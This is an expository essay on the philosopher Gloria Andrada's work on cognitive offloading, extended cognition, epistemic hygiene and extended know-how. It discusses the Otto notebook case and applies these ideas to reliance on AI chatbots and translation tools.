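# Gloria Andrada on cognitive offloading, AI tools and human epistemic agency

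## Thinking with tools and the question Andrada asks

People do much of their thinking with tools. They add on calculators, find their way by satellite navigation, keep their appointments in a phone, and now ask AI systems to draft, summarise and solve problems. Philosophers of mind and epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask whether people lose or gain something as knowers when they hand part of their thinking to a tool. In *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, the philosopher Neil Levy traces the worry about loss to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. Levy grants that the worry has some basis, since calculators have probably made people much worse at mental arithmetic than they used to be.

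A single experiment can show both gains and losses from using AI. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of high-school students learning a new mathematical concept. Students with an AI tool that would solve the practice problems for them did better at practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took without AI. A third group practised with an AI tutor that probed their knowledge without giving them the answers, and they did no worse on the test than the students who had never had AI.

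The philosopher Gloria Andrada has spent her career studying this sort of reliance. According to her CV on Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese register of researchers, she received her doctorate from the Autonomous University of Madrid in 2020, was a lecturer at UCLA in 2021–2022, and then held a research post at NOVA University Lisbon. She is now at the Institute of Philosophy of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) in Madrid. Her profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists her fields as philosophy of mind, philosophy of cognitive science and epistemology. She currently works on cognitive development and on how culture shapes perception and feeling, especially through generative AI and augmented reality.

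Andrada put the question about AI most directly in a book review, *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She was responding to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who had called for AI systems that amplify human abilities. Andrada argued that being able to do more, and more easily, does not always amplify an ability. A person may instead be outsourcing it to a computer, getting the result without having the ability themselves. Her example was GPS, which growing evidence suggests does not always have a good effect on people's own ability to navigate.

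### Offloading and extension

Cognitive offloading is the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work a task demands. Psychologists can study this reduction in effort without taking a view on what minds are. Extended cognition is the philosophical thesis that tools outside the body can, under certain conditions, be parts of a person's cognitive processes and not merely aids to them.

The two often go together. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps, and they can turn a shape on the screen by pressing a button or turn it in their heads. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players press the button to find out whether a shape would fit, not only to put it in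 place. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), the paper that started the modern debate, treats this on-screen turning as part of the player's thinking. So the player saves work and, if Clark and Chalmers are right, thinks partly on the screen.

But offloading can happen without extension. A tourist who looks up a museum's address once in a guidebook avoids memorising it. Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to say that the guidebook was part of the tourist's memory, and that the tourist already believed the museum was at that address before looking it up.

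Extension can also happen without offloading. Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. Writing may well be harder work than thinking the topic over in an armchair. If the page is part of her thinking, it is because of what she can do with sentences once they are in front of her, whether or not writing saves her effort. So if a study shows only that people work less hard with AI, we can conclude little about whether the AI has become part of how they think.

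### Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers built their main argument around two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga hears about the exhibition, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

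Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, since most of what anyone believes is stored in memory without being thought about. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto likewise believed it before he opened his notebook. Their argument is about how we explain actions. We explain Inga's walk by her desire to go to the museum and her belief about where it is, without mentioning any beliefs about her own memory. We could explain Otto's walk by his desire, his belief that the address is in the notebook, and the fact that the notebook contains "53rd Street". But then we would have to mention the notebook when explaining nearly everything Otto does, and this would explain nothing more than his desire and his belief about where the museum is.

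They make this clearer with Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, and so walks there. The two men's brains are alike, so if their beliefs differ, the difference must be in their notebooks.

An opponent can insist that Otto believes nothing about the address until he looks. Clark and Chalmers reply that the opponent must then identify a relevant difference between Otto and Inga, and they go through the candidates. Somebody could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto cannot read his notebook in the dark, but Inga does not lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. Otto has to look at a page, whereas Inga just remembers. They accept that this last difference is real, but say it concerns how retrieval feels and does not change the information's role in guiding action.

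They did not think every notebook would qualify, and they picked out four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting the notebook, he can easily get at the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and he consciously endorsed it at some earlier time, which is why it is there. They had doubts about the fourth feature, since a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception without endorsing them. Later discussion has mostly settled on three conditions, which Clark calls "glue and trust": availability, easy access, and more or less automatic endorsement.

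Some philosophers expect a further sign, transparency-in-use, in which a skilled user attends to the task rather than the tool. In *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, Andrada (2020) questioned how extended-mind theorists describe this transparency and allowed for some conscious attention within extended thinking.

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, good with them, and trusting. Smartphones have since solved most of the problems with availability and access, but endorsement is harder. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically endorse what a large language model tells them, and concludes that a well-used model fails the classical conditions: "it is consulted, not extended." This awkwardly implies that a gullible user comes closer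 to having an extended mind than a careful one. A chatbot's answer also lacks the history of Otto's entries, because the user has usually not seen or endorsed it before. However, the same paper reports that Clark himself, with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes, sees a convergence between the extended-mind thesis and language models that retrieve documents before they answer.

### Parity or complementarity

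Clark and Chalmers's verdict on Otto rests on a test that philosophers now call the Parity Principle. When something outside a person's head helps with a task, we should count the process as part of their cognition if we would do so without hesitation were it happening inside their head. Clark and Chalmers motivate the test with a third way of rotating shapes, a future neural implant that does it as fast as the computer. The implant's work looks as cognitive as ordinary mental rotation. When the person presses the button instead, the computer does the same computation outside the skull, and treating it differently for that reason would assume what is in dispute.

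The philosopher John Sutton proposed a different guide in 2010, the Complementarity Principle. It holds that the external parts of a cognitive system need not copy the format, workings or function of the internal parts, and that the person thinks better because the two contribute different things. Sutton drew on the psychologist Merlin Donald, who contrasted engrams, the brain's memory traces, with exograms, which are symbols stored outside it. Exograms usually last longer and move more easily from one medium to another, and people can retrieve and rework them in more ways. A notebook that worked exactly like human memory would lose and muddle information, so it would be of little use to Otto. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the idea is that the process spanning person and tool arises from their interaction and would not be the same process without the tool.

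Philosophers call these the first and second waves of extended cognition, though the two are not sharply separate. Clark and Chalmers had already described language as a complement to our inner states rather than a mirror of them.

Andrada, in *Epistemic complementarity* (2021), takes Sutton's side. She gives the Parity Principle credit for clearing away a prejudice in favour of biology. Her objection is to what epistemologists then did with it. Having looked for likenesses between tools and brains, they tended to assume that a tool needs no more looking after than a brain does. Human senses have a long history of evolutionary testing, and when they work well they are mostly reliable without their owner doing anything about it. A smartwatch has no such history. Its reliability depends on its apps, on the people who designed them, and on what the wearer has put into it, and a wearer with dementia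 may need training and a caregiver's help to keep the contents in order. Someone who asks only whether the watch does the same job as memory will miss all of this, and with it much of what decides whether the wearer ends up with knowledge. (Andrada's term for the practices that keep a person's ways of forming beliefs reliable is epistemic hygiene.)

Her second reason is that people differ. A theorist who thinks easily and remembers well may take that experience as the standard for everyone. Complementarity directs attention to the particular person and device, and to the training and help around them.

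Extension then becomes a matter of degree. How closely a tool is integrated with its user depends on the user's cognitive profile and the tool's properties. A highly integrated tool is part of the cognitive system, while a loosely integrated one is only a tool, or a scaffold that supports thinking from outside, and there is no sharp line between the two. Clark and Chalmers also allowed for cases with no definite answer, such as the owner of a Filofax (a paper personal organiser) who often acts without checking it. But for them a case becomes less clear as it becomes less like Otto's, whereas Andrada looks at how well very different parts work together. On her view, whether a chatbot is part of the user's mind may have no yes-or-no answer for many users.

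It also makes the "consulted, not extended" verdict less secure. If the outer parts of a person's thinking may differ from the inner ones, then the need to check a language model may be just such a difference from memory, which would not stop the model from being part of the user's thinking. Andrada argued this way about the smartwatch, but the 2021 chapter does not address whether the argument also applies to a system that composes fluent new text on any subject.

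The chapter also assumes that extended cognition occurs in many actual cases. It does not refute the view that Otto has no belief until he opens the notebook. A reader who holds that view could still accept much of what Andrada says about training, design and caregivers, since these affect how reliable Otto's information is whether or not the watch counts as part of his mind.

Andrada later took the thesis further. The philosopher Tillmann Vierkant holds that nobody can believe at will. On his view, deliberate mental acts, like acts with tools, influence beliefs only indirectly, and the beliefs themselves follow the evidence. In *Tinkering extended minds*, Andrada (2023) asked whether calling the tools' part "indirect" leaves an unextended core in place as the real thinker. She raised this as a worry and did not claim to have settled it, but it bears on how to interpret experiments like the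 one with the mathematics students. Clark and Chalmers expect a person's competence to drop when they lose an external part of their thinking, just as it would if they lost part of their brain. So we can't tell from a drop alone whether the tool had extended the person or merely stood in for them. It is more informative that the students who let AI do their practice problems ended up behind students who had never used it.

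### Which of her texts are about AI

Andrada has no single treatise on offloading to AI. Going by her publication list on PhilPeople, most of her relevant work concerns tools in general. This includes "Mind the notebook" (2019), the 2020 article on transparency, the 2021 chapter, "Extending knowledge-how" (2022), "Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind" (2022, with Smart and Clowes), "Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension" (2024, with J. Adam Carter), and "Adaptive Preferences and Extended Cognition" (2025). "Does know-how need to be autonomous?" (2024) is about performance enhancement. Of her two blog commentaries from 2023, one is the reply to Vierkant and the other, The Brains Blog's *Extended Mind-Wandering or Mind Invasion?*, is about absent-minded smartphone use.

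Three texts deal with AI directly. In *Varieties of transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart discuss reflective transparency, or what people can and should be able to see of AI systems. They wrote the paper in 2021 and it appeared online in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, though it cites the companion chatbot Replika. The review of Shneiderman's book followed in 2023. Andrada's *Beauty Filters in Self-Perception* (2025) studies how AI photo filters affect the way people see their own faces, but using these filters doesn't involve handing over a mental task.

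In "Mind-Technology Problems for Know-How Anti-Intellectualism" (2025), Andrada and Carter discuss what advancing technology means for the view that knowing how to do something consists in having an ability. A published reply, "Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities" (2025), connects their discussion to smart technologies meant to make people morally better.

No title on the PhilPeople list mentions chatbots or language models, even though generative AI is among her current interests. Applying her arguments to ChatGPT or Claude therefore requires some extrapolation. It requires the least for her claims about skill, which the 2023 review already applies to AI, and the most for her claims about memory aids, because Otto's notebook gives him back his own words and a chatbot does not.

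## How someone can rely on a tool and still know

Even if Otto's notebook is part of his memory, he may not know where the museum is, because a belief can be false or true only by luck. Extended knowledge is knowledge produced by a cognitive process that includes an external tool. To have it, Otto presumably needs more than the right address on the page. Perhaps he should also keep checking that the notebook is reliable, but then it starts to look less like part of his memory and more like a tool he uses.

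### The extended knowledge dilemma

Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, turned this worry into a dilemma with two premises.

One premise, which Clark took from the epistemologist Duncan Pritchard, is that knowing something requires some awareness of where the belief comes from. Pritchard imagined a man called Temp who reads a room's temperature off a thermometer. The thermometer is faulty, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are reliably true, yet he doesn't know the temperature, because his success owes nothing to any ability of his own. Pritchard gave Otto more credit because Otto had noticed that his memory was failing and had chosen the notebook to make up for it. But Pritchard found it hard to see how Otto's true beliefs could be knowledge if Otto had no idea that the notebook was reliable, or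 why.

The other premise is that a tool can be part of someone's mind only if it goes mostly unnoticed. People don't usually inspect their memory before relying on it. Clark argued that the more Otto treats the notebook as a source that might be right or wrong, the less it plays the role that memory plays for everyone else.

On any single occasion when Otto looks up the address, we can have "knowing Otto or extended Otto, but not both." If he attends to the notebook's reliability, he may know the address, but the notebook is at that moment a piece of outside equipment. If he doesn't attend to its reliability, the notebook may be part of his mind, but he doesn't know the address.

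Clark responded by denying that knowledge requires awareness. He relied on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and corrects itself when it is wrong. On this theory, the brain also estimates how far to trust each source of information, so it gives less weight to vision in fog. Clark imagined a second thermometer reader, Temp2, whose hidden helper takes Wednesdays off. Her brain comes to associate signs of Wednesday, such as the word on her computer screen, with bad readings, and on Wednesdays she ignores the thermometer without ever thinking about it. If the helper's day off moved to Tuesday, her brain would slowly adjust. Clark counted this as real epistemic hygiene, and he thought Otto's brain could keep track of the notebook in the same way, so that Otto would have knowledge without having to inspect anything.

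Temp2 can learn only if there is some sign that the bad readings are bad. When Clark first described the Wednesday problem, the projects that Temp based on the readings tended to fail. Someone who gets a false date from a chatbot and never uses the date receives no such correction, so their brain has nothing to learn from. Clark did allow for conscious checking. If a calculator shows a number far from his rough estimate, he can ask whether the device is faulty or he mistyped. But he thought that such scrutiny temporarily works against the mind's extension, and that it is "icing on the cake" as far as having a mind goes.

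### Careful Otto

In "Mind the notebook", Andrada denied that a tool must go unnoticed to be part of the mind. Her example was Careful Otto, who takes deliberate care over his notebook's reliability while still using it as his memory. His counterpart, Careful Inga, takes the same sort of care over what she remembers.

Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022) restate the core of the argument in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*. Something is a memory system because it stores information selectively and retrieves it when the context calls for it, which it can do whatever its owner thinks about it. Inga's memory is still part of her mind when she wonders whether she has remembered correctly, so Otto's notebook should still be part of his when he wonders about an entry.

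In her 2020 article on transparency, Andrada supported her argument with research on skill. She cited John Sutton and colleagues, who hold that skilled people connect thinking with doing as they go, and the philosopher Barbara Montero, who describes a classical guitarist who monitors his movements and thinks about what to do next while he performs. Andrada used this work to challenge Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's view, which many philosophers had accepted, that experts act automatically and only beginners need to pay attention. Attention also needn't feel like effort, as when someone is absorbed in a video game. And Otto has to read his notes, so he could hardly be unaware of the notebook.

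The guitarist is only a partial model for Careful Otto, though. The guitarist attends to his hands to play well, and he isn't asking whether to trust his guitar. The research shows that attention can accompany fluent skill, but it doesn't settle whether doubt can. On that question, Andrada has to rely on her argument about what memory does.

Naeem, in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, replies that extension does require transparent use, but that people can use a thing transparently while also attending to it. A scientist watching her own brain activity on a monitor is looking at her brain while still thinking with it. For Naeem, a tool stays outside the mind when the user has to work out the answer from the tool's own properties. Some blind people wear a device that turns a camera's images into touches on the forehead. A novice feels the touches and infers that there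 is a chair ahead, while an experienced user simply perceives a chair. Naeem also applies extension to processes rather than objects, so the same object can be used transparently in one process but not in another.

This allows for much of what Careful Otto does. He might check and correct his notebook on Sunday evening, then read the address on Monday and set off. The Sunday check and the Monday lookup are different processes, and Naeem could accept that the Monday one is extended. Even Clark claimed only that the notebook looks external while Otto is inspecting it. The dilemma depends largely on assuming that Otto does all his checking while looking something up. Naeem and Andrada would still disagree about an Otto who studies the handwriting of each entry before deciding whether to trust it.

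### Telling a part of the mind from a tool

In the 2020 article, Andrada proposed that extensions of the mind have a distinctive feel. This would explain why Otto's notebook is part of his mind and a guidebook isn't, even though he can notice the notebook and doubt it. She drew on the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont, who argues that people's sense of owning their bodies includes an urge to protect them. Otto's notebook would feel familiar to him, and he would also feel something like ownership, since losing it would be a disaster. Andrada conceded that familiarity alone isn't enough, because a calculator can be familiar too. But people also feel protective of wedding rings, which do no thinking for them, so adding protectiveness doesn't seem to be enough either.

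By 2022 she and her co-authors had given up on using experience to test whether a tool is part of the mind. Smart and colleagues point out that we can tell a piston is part of a car's engine without asking how anything feels, and that researchers who ask whether a spider's cognition extends beyond its body have no access to the spider's experience. If Otto had no experiences but behaved exactly as he does, we would have the same reasons to credit him with beliefs. A tool also doesn't stop being part of the mind just because the user notices it. When a pen breaks halfway through a long multiplication, the user looks at the pen, but the calculation stops because the pen broke, not because the user noticed it.

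They look instead at what we are willing to credit to the person. We say that a fluent user of pen and paper can do long multiplication, but when someone is struggling, we ask whether he can even use the method. An ability or belief is extended when we credit it to a person and exercising it involves things outside the body. Ease of use matters because it accompanies the fluency that leads us to credit the person.

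Unnoticed technology gives another reason not to rely on experience. White, Clark and colleagues (2025) considered homes and classrooms fitted with smart systems that learn about people in the background, without an interface. They found that neither transparency nor the "trust and glue" conditions were well suited to describing how people engage with such places. Not noticing a system is hardly enough to make it part of someone's mind.

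The credit test has a weakness too, because it partly restates the dispute. Someone who thinks that minds stop at the skull will say that the ability belongs to the person and the pen together. Otto's checks must also mostly end in acceptance if his notebook entries are to count as his beliefs. If he reads "53rd Street", decides that it must be wrong and goes somewhere else, Smart and colleagues see no reason to say that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street. This doesn't refute "Mind the notebook", which was about the processes that produce knowledge and took no stand on whether a notebook can contain beliefs. The problem matters more for less reliable tools, because a careful user will often reject what they offer, and then there is little case for saying that she believed it all along.

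### The right amount of checking

In the 2021 chapter, Andrada describes this care as minimal epistemic hygiene. It requires that a person's way of forming beliefs be reliable and that the person react when its reliability changes. They can do this actively, by deliberately inspecting a device or asking where a piece of information came from, or passively, through unconscious mechanisms like Temp2's or habits that have become automatic.

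Many epistemologists had decided how much of each a tool requires by analogy with the brain. J. Adam Carter stated the analogy formally in 2013. He proposed that someone who uses an external process knows a thing if we would unhesitatingly say they knew it had the process gone on in their head. People don't normally audit their memories, so by this reasoning it seems arbitrary to demand that they audit their notebooks, and passive hygiene should be enough for both.

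Andrada thinks this sets the wrong standard, because a device doesn't keep itself reliable the way healthy senses mostly do. Her epistemic complementarity principle holds that people who know something through a tool need not engage with it as they do with their own memory or senses. Instead, "different hygienic epistemic practices might be required for flexible extended knowing." She isn't asking everyone to check everything, since the right practice depends on the user's body and cognitive profile, the tool's properties and the social setting.

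Andrada distinguishes a tool that keeps working from one that gives true information, since people call both "reliable". A chatbot that is never offline can still be wrong. Her account of the social setting draws on the epistemologist Sanford Goldberg, who argues that someone who buys a device from a recognised manufacturer is entitled to expect that its makers followed the relevant standards. Goldberg also describes environments designed to make knowing easier, such as a classroom with vetted materials. The better such practices are, the less the individual has to do.

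She also warns against too much hygiene. Excessive checking can be bad for a person as a knower, just as excessive washing is bad for the body. The chapter doesn't say how much checking is too much, but an Otto who phoned the museum to confirm every entry would get nothing from his notebook, and he might talk himself out of true beliefs.

In her example, Otto has mild dementia and wears a smartwatch. When he finds something worth remembering, he records a voice note, and in the afternoon he transfers his plans and directions to a reminders app. Every two weeks he uses these to meet Inga and go to the museum. What would it take for him to know when he is meeting her?

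Andrada considers Otto, his watch and the setting in which he uses it. Dementia affects his short-term memory, planning and ability to monitor his own behaviour, so the afternoon routine is hard for him. The watch is strapped to him, so he is unlikely to leave it behind, but he can customise it heavily, and its contents are only as good as what he puts in. Studies of patients suggest that smartwatches help people who have been carefully trained to use them. Without training or help, Otto might not gain any knowledge from the watch. He can, however, reasonably trust the designers to have made the GPS accurate, so he needn't check that himself.

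The second part of hygiene is reacting when reliability changes. If someone tampered with the watch, Otto would probably not notice. Andrada therefore assigns some of the monitoring to an app that buzzes when something is wrong, the layout of Otto's home, and a caregiver named Greg. In her revised version of the case, Otto and Greg update the reminders together.

Andrada considers the objection that Otto now controls so little of the process that neither the thinking nor the knowledge is his, and she calls it a central challenge for her approach. One reply is that people can know things while depending on others. Pritchard's character Jenny, for example, gets off a train in a strange town, asks a sensible-looking passer-by for directions and so comes to know the way. Otto may know his plans in the same way, with Greg's help. But nobody thinks the passer-by became part of Jenny's mind, so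 the comparison supports the claim that Otto has knowledge without showing that this knowledge is extended.

### Two chatbots

Andrada's chapter doesn't mention chatbots, so the following example is not hers, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose two chatbots each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one guesses 59% of the time and the other guesses 4% of the time, and both otherwise admit that they don't know.

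| | Guesses on 59% | Guesses on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| False answers | about 24 | about 2 |
| No answer | about 16 | about 38 |
| Share of given answers that are false | about 28% | about 3% |

No single habit of checking suits both chatbots. Someone who accepts every answer picks up about 24 false beliefs from the chatbot that guesses often and about two from the other. If they check every answer instead, they find about one mistake in every three or four answers from the frequent guesser, which is probably worth the trouble. With the other chatbot they would check nearly 40 answers for each mistake, which is probably a waste of time unless a mistake would be serious, as with the dose of a medicine.

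Casual use could easily mislead people about which chatbot needs more checking. The frequent guesser answers 84 questions and the other only 62, so the less reliable chatbot looks more helpful. Checking ten randomly chosen answers from each would be a better guide. The frequent guesser would get about three wrong on average, while the other would get all ten right about three times in four.

The user and the setting also matter. A historian who asks a chatbot about her own period will spot many errors that her students would have to look up. A school librarian who tests chatbots and tells pupils which ones to check does for them some of what Greg does for Otto. And if a company replaces the model behind a familiar name, the trust a user built up in the old model may not be warranted for the new one.

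### Extensions or scaffolds

None of this advice about chatbots assumed that a chatbot is part of anyone's mind, and the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini thinks we can do without that assumption generally. In *Scaffolding Knowledge*, Tanesini (2022) treats notebooks, maps and calculators as scaffolds, which people build into their surroundings to make problems easier. For example, when people stand in a queue, nobody has to remember who arrived first, because anyone can see the order, provided that nobody pushes in. The queue turns a memory task into a perceptual one without enlarging anyone's memory, and she thinks notebooks and shopping lists do the same.

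Tanesini and Andrada both start from Donald and Sutton's point that notebooks are useful because they differ from biological memory. Andrada concludes that a mind can have very different kinds of parts. Tanesini concludes that notebooks are not extensions of memory, and warns that if similarity doesn't matter, it becomes hard to deny that books and the whole web are part of the mind. She adds that Otto is a misleading example because his notebook is personal and makes up for an impairment, whereas most information tools are standardised products that people use to enhance normal abilities.

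Andrada can answer the worry about books and the web. On her view, extension depends on how closely a tool is integrated with its user, and a library is not closely integrated with anyone. But by the same reasoning, most people's chatbots are probably scaffolds too.

Her advice on hygiene still holds despite this. Tanesini, who rejects the view that these tools extend the mind, also wants epistemologists to evaluate tools, surroundings and social norms as well as individual believers. Andrada says in a footnote that her principle covers cognitive systems whether they are "embedded or extended". An embedded system is one that a tool supports from outside. The people who most need her chapter are those who believe in extended minds, because they are tempted to think that a notebook needs no more care than a memory. Someone who saw the notebook as an outside support from the start would have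 had no reason to think so.

The two views disagree about whose achievement the result is. Tanesini says people often "succeed more by contributing less", and on her account much of the credit for a calculator's answer goes to the generations who developed such tools. If the tool is part of the user, more of the credit can go to the user.

Tanesini also points out that the more people hand over to their tools, the less able they are to verify those tools independently. She thinks the problem is worst with automated systems trained on big data, whose workings even their operators often can't understand. Ordinary users are coming to share some of Otto's predicament. Advice to check more carefully is of limited use to people who have no independent way to check, and like Otto, they will have to depend on someone else to do part of the checking.

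## When a skill that depends on a tool is the user's own

Otto's notebook gives him information, but people often want AI to produce something, such as a finished letter, a working program or an analysis of their data. Does someone who can reliably produce these things with AI have the skill of producing them? This is a question about knowledge-how, or knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing that something is the case.

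Philosophers disagree about what knowledge-how is. Intellectualists think it is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, a woman knows how to ride a bike if, roughly, she knows that a particular method is a way to ride a bike. Anti-intellectualists, following Gilbert Ryle's work in the 1940s, think she knows how because of her abilities or dispositions, whatever facts she also knows. They usually require more than the ability to produce a result reliably. In Katherine Hawley's example, Susie believes that she annoys Joe by smoking, but he is actually annoyed by the way she taps her cigarette box whenever she smokes. Susie can annoy Joe very reliably, but she doesn't know how to annoy him.

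In *Extended Knowledge-How* (2016), Carter and Czarnecki argued that how a tool could extend know-how depends on which side of this dispute is right. If know-how is factual knowledge, extending it is much like extending any other knowledge, and the example of Otto's notebook already covers it. If know-how is an ability, a tool might instead extend it by being part of the state that lets a person succeed non-accidentally.

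### Extending a skill or outsourcing it

Andrada (2022), in *Extending knowledge-how*, objected that Carter and Czarnecki's account doesn't properly separate extended know-how from cognitive outsourcing, in which the resulting ability or achievement isn't the user's own.

Two invented users, Marta and Paul, illustrate the difficulty. Both use AI to translate English medical leaflets into Spanish. Marta reads Spanish well. She tells the system who the readers will be, notices when it addresses elderly patients too casually, and rewrites an ambiguous sentence about doses. Paul reads no Spanish, so he pastes in the English and sends off whatever comes back. Paul has the better system, so their finished leaflets are equally good.

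Paul's success is no accident, since his system is good and he would succeed again tomorrow. If know-how requires only a reliable ability to get the result, and a tool can be part of that ability, then Paul knows how to translate into Spanish. But he seems more like someone who has hired a translator than someone who knows how to translate.

Andrada considered solving the problem by looking at how the person and the tool divide the task. She found this unsatisfactory, but thought its failure showed how much the person's skilled interaction with the tool matters. Marta and Paul illustrate how counting contributions could go wrong. Paul might spend all afternoon retyping old leaflets and laying out the pages, while on a good day Marta changes nothing. Paul would then have done more of the work, even though only Marta would have caught a mistake.

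Andrada herself proposes that the hybrid ability, which involves both the person and the tool, must be self-regulated. Marta seems to meet this condition. She compares each draft with what she wants and changes her instructions or the text when the two differ. If the company replaced the model with a worse one, she would find more to correct and might stop using it. Paul's leaflets would get worse, and he would find out only if somebody complained. So Marta has extended know-how, while Paul has outsourced the translation.

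Now suppose Paul buys a second AI system that checks the first one's translations and sends back the bad sentences. The process corrects itself, but Paul still can't correct it, so it is unclear whether his ability is self-regulated. In her work on knowledge, Andrada let an app and a caregiver do some of Otto's monitoring. If she allowed the same for skill, Paul could acquire know-how by buying more software, and it would again be hard to tell extension from outsourcing. The condition works better if the person has to do a good part of the regulating. How much is still an open question, because even Marta may have to trust the system about the name of a rare drug.

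Zhang (2023), in *Practical knowledge without practical expertise*, argues instead that know-how can itself be outsourced. Zhang describes this as a social kind of cognitive extension that doesn't depend on the extended-mind thesis. Someone who accepts this could say that Paul knows how to translate and lacks only expertise. The disagreement is partly about words. Either way, Paul can't tell a good leaflet from a dangerous one, so a hospital would have good reason to prefer Marta.

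### Whether know-how must be autonomous

Suppose a surgeon puts a chip in Tom's brain overnight, and in the morning he can play a sonata whenever he tries, with no idea how he does it. Does Tom know how to play the piano? Carter's book *Autonomous Knowledge* is about this sort of radical enhancement. As Tweedt explains in a review of the book, Carter thinks that knowledge must be the subject's own, not compelled by an external device, and he argues for an autonomy condition on know-how as well. According to *Skills and savoir-faire*, which criticises Carter's proposal, Carter requires both a reliable ability and some intellectual grasp of the method behind it. On that account, Tom doesn't know how to play, because he has no grasp of the method.

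In "Does know-how need to be autonomous?", Andrada points out that Carter requires know-how to be autonomous in enhanced performers but not in unenhanced ones. The exemption matters because of young children. A four-year-old seems to know how to catch a ball but may have little grasp of her method, so if all know-how had to be autonomous, she might turn out not to know how to catch. Andrada argues that either all know-how must be autonomous or none need be. She thinks all of it must be, along the lines Carter describes, and that children can still meet this condition.

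There is good reason to apply one rule to enhanced and unenhanced performers. If being unenhanced excused a performer from understanding what she does, we would be favouring biology again, which extended-mind theorists set out to stop doing. A single rule need not conflict with Andrada's earlier insistence that tools need different care from brains, because people can meet the same condition in different ways. Perhaps the child meets it by lowering her hands for a low throw, while Tom would have to find out what his chip does.

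A lot depends on how much grasp is enough. Robertson (2024), in *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How*, argues that Carter hasn't dealt with the worry that his account excludes less sophisticated agents. If the required grasp is slight enough for any toddler to have, Tom may acquire it after a week at the piano, but a requirement demanding enough to exclude him may also exclude many adults who ride bicycles well and can't explain how they balance.

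Andrada says in a note that she hopes to return to how owning an ability relates to regulating it. A person can do one without the other. Tom might learn to correct his playing by ear without understanding the chip, and an engineer who understood the chip might be unable to fix a wrong note. Marta, similarly, can correct the translations without knowing how a language model produces them. If autonomy required that knowledge, hardly any AI user, however skilled, would have autonomous know-how. It seems more reasonable to require that Marta understand what she is doing with the system and where it tends to go wrong.

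### Acting on knowledge kept in a tool

A clown who tumbles on purpose controls the fall in a way that a clumsy person who trips does not. Many philosophers explain the difference by what the clown knows. Elizabeth Anscombe held that someone who does a thing intentionally knows that she is doing it. Others hold that she must know how to do it, which is why a lawyer might defend someone charged with hacking by showing that he can't write code. In *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, Carter and Andrada (2024) asked whether all of this knowledge has to be in the head.

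Carter and Andrada imagine Inga and Otto each driving about 50 hours from New York to Los Angeles. Inga has memorised the map, and Otto has the route in his notebook. Neither will be consciously thinking "I am driving to Los Angeles" the whole way. Similarly, people driving home can signal and turn intentionally without any conscious belief that they are doing so. If knowledge controls actions like these, some of it must be stored knowledge. Clark and Chalmers had argued that Otto stores his beliefs in the notebook. Someone who insists that the knowledge must be in the head would have to say that Inga is driving to Los Angeles intentionally and Otto isn't, which Carter and Andrada find hard to accept.

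Otto's control might still be explained without placing any knowledge outside his head, because he may know, in his head, that following his notebook is a way to get to Los Angeles. Similarly, a driver who follows satellite navigation to an unfamiliar village goes there intentionally, and we can say so without claiming that she already knew the route. Carter and Andrada's conclusion is in any case conditional. They argue that people who explain control by knowledge have reason to let some of that knowledge be outside the head, but they don't defend Anscombe's principle or extended cognition itself.

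In their example about skill, three decorators each choose excellent colours for a museum. Amy has normal colour vision and a trained eye. Charles is colour-blind, picks at random and gets lucky. Neil, whom they based on the artist Neil Harbisson, is also colour-blind, but an "Eyeborg" attached to his skull lets him perceive colours as sounds. He has become a master at combining colours, and seems to coordinate them just as intentionally as Amy does. But if skills depend only on the body a person was born with, Neil has no more skill with colour than Charles.

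Carter and Andrada separate having a skill from being in a position to use it. A pilot at home still knows how to land a plane. An opponent could use this distinction to argue that Neil's skill is all in his brain, and that the Eyeborg, like the pilot's cockpit, is only part of the situation in which he uses it. They reply by comparing Neil with someone who would be bad at identifying colours even with an Eyeborg. When neither of them has the device, Neil still has a skill that the other lacks, and they think we explain this better if his skill depends partly on the Eyeborg. That seems doubtful, because Neil's years of practice would have changed his brain, which could explain the difference. Their comparison with a cochlear implant is more convincing. If someone had worn one from birth, it would be odd to deny that it was part of their hearing.

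Carter and Andrada use the Parity Principle to decide which tools can be part of a skill, although Andrada had criticised epistemologists for relying on it too heavily. The test is generous to AI, because we would probably call what Paul's translation system does thinking if it all happened inside his head. Carter and Andrada say that their parity principle for skills isn't a theory of know-how, so we still need self-regulation to distinguish Paul from Marta. If we combine the two papers, Marta intentionally translates the leaflet, while Paul only intentionally gets it translated.

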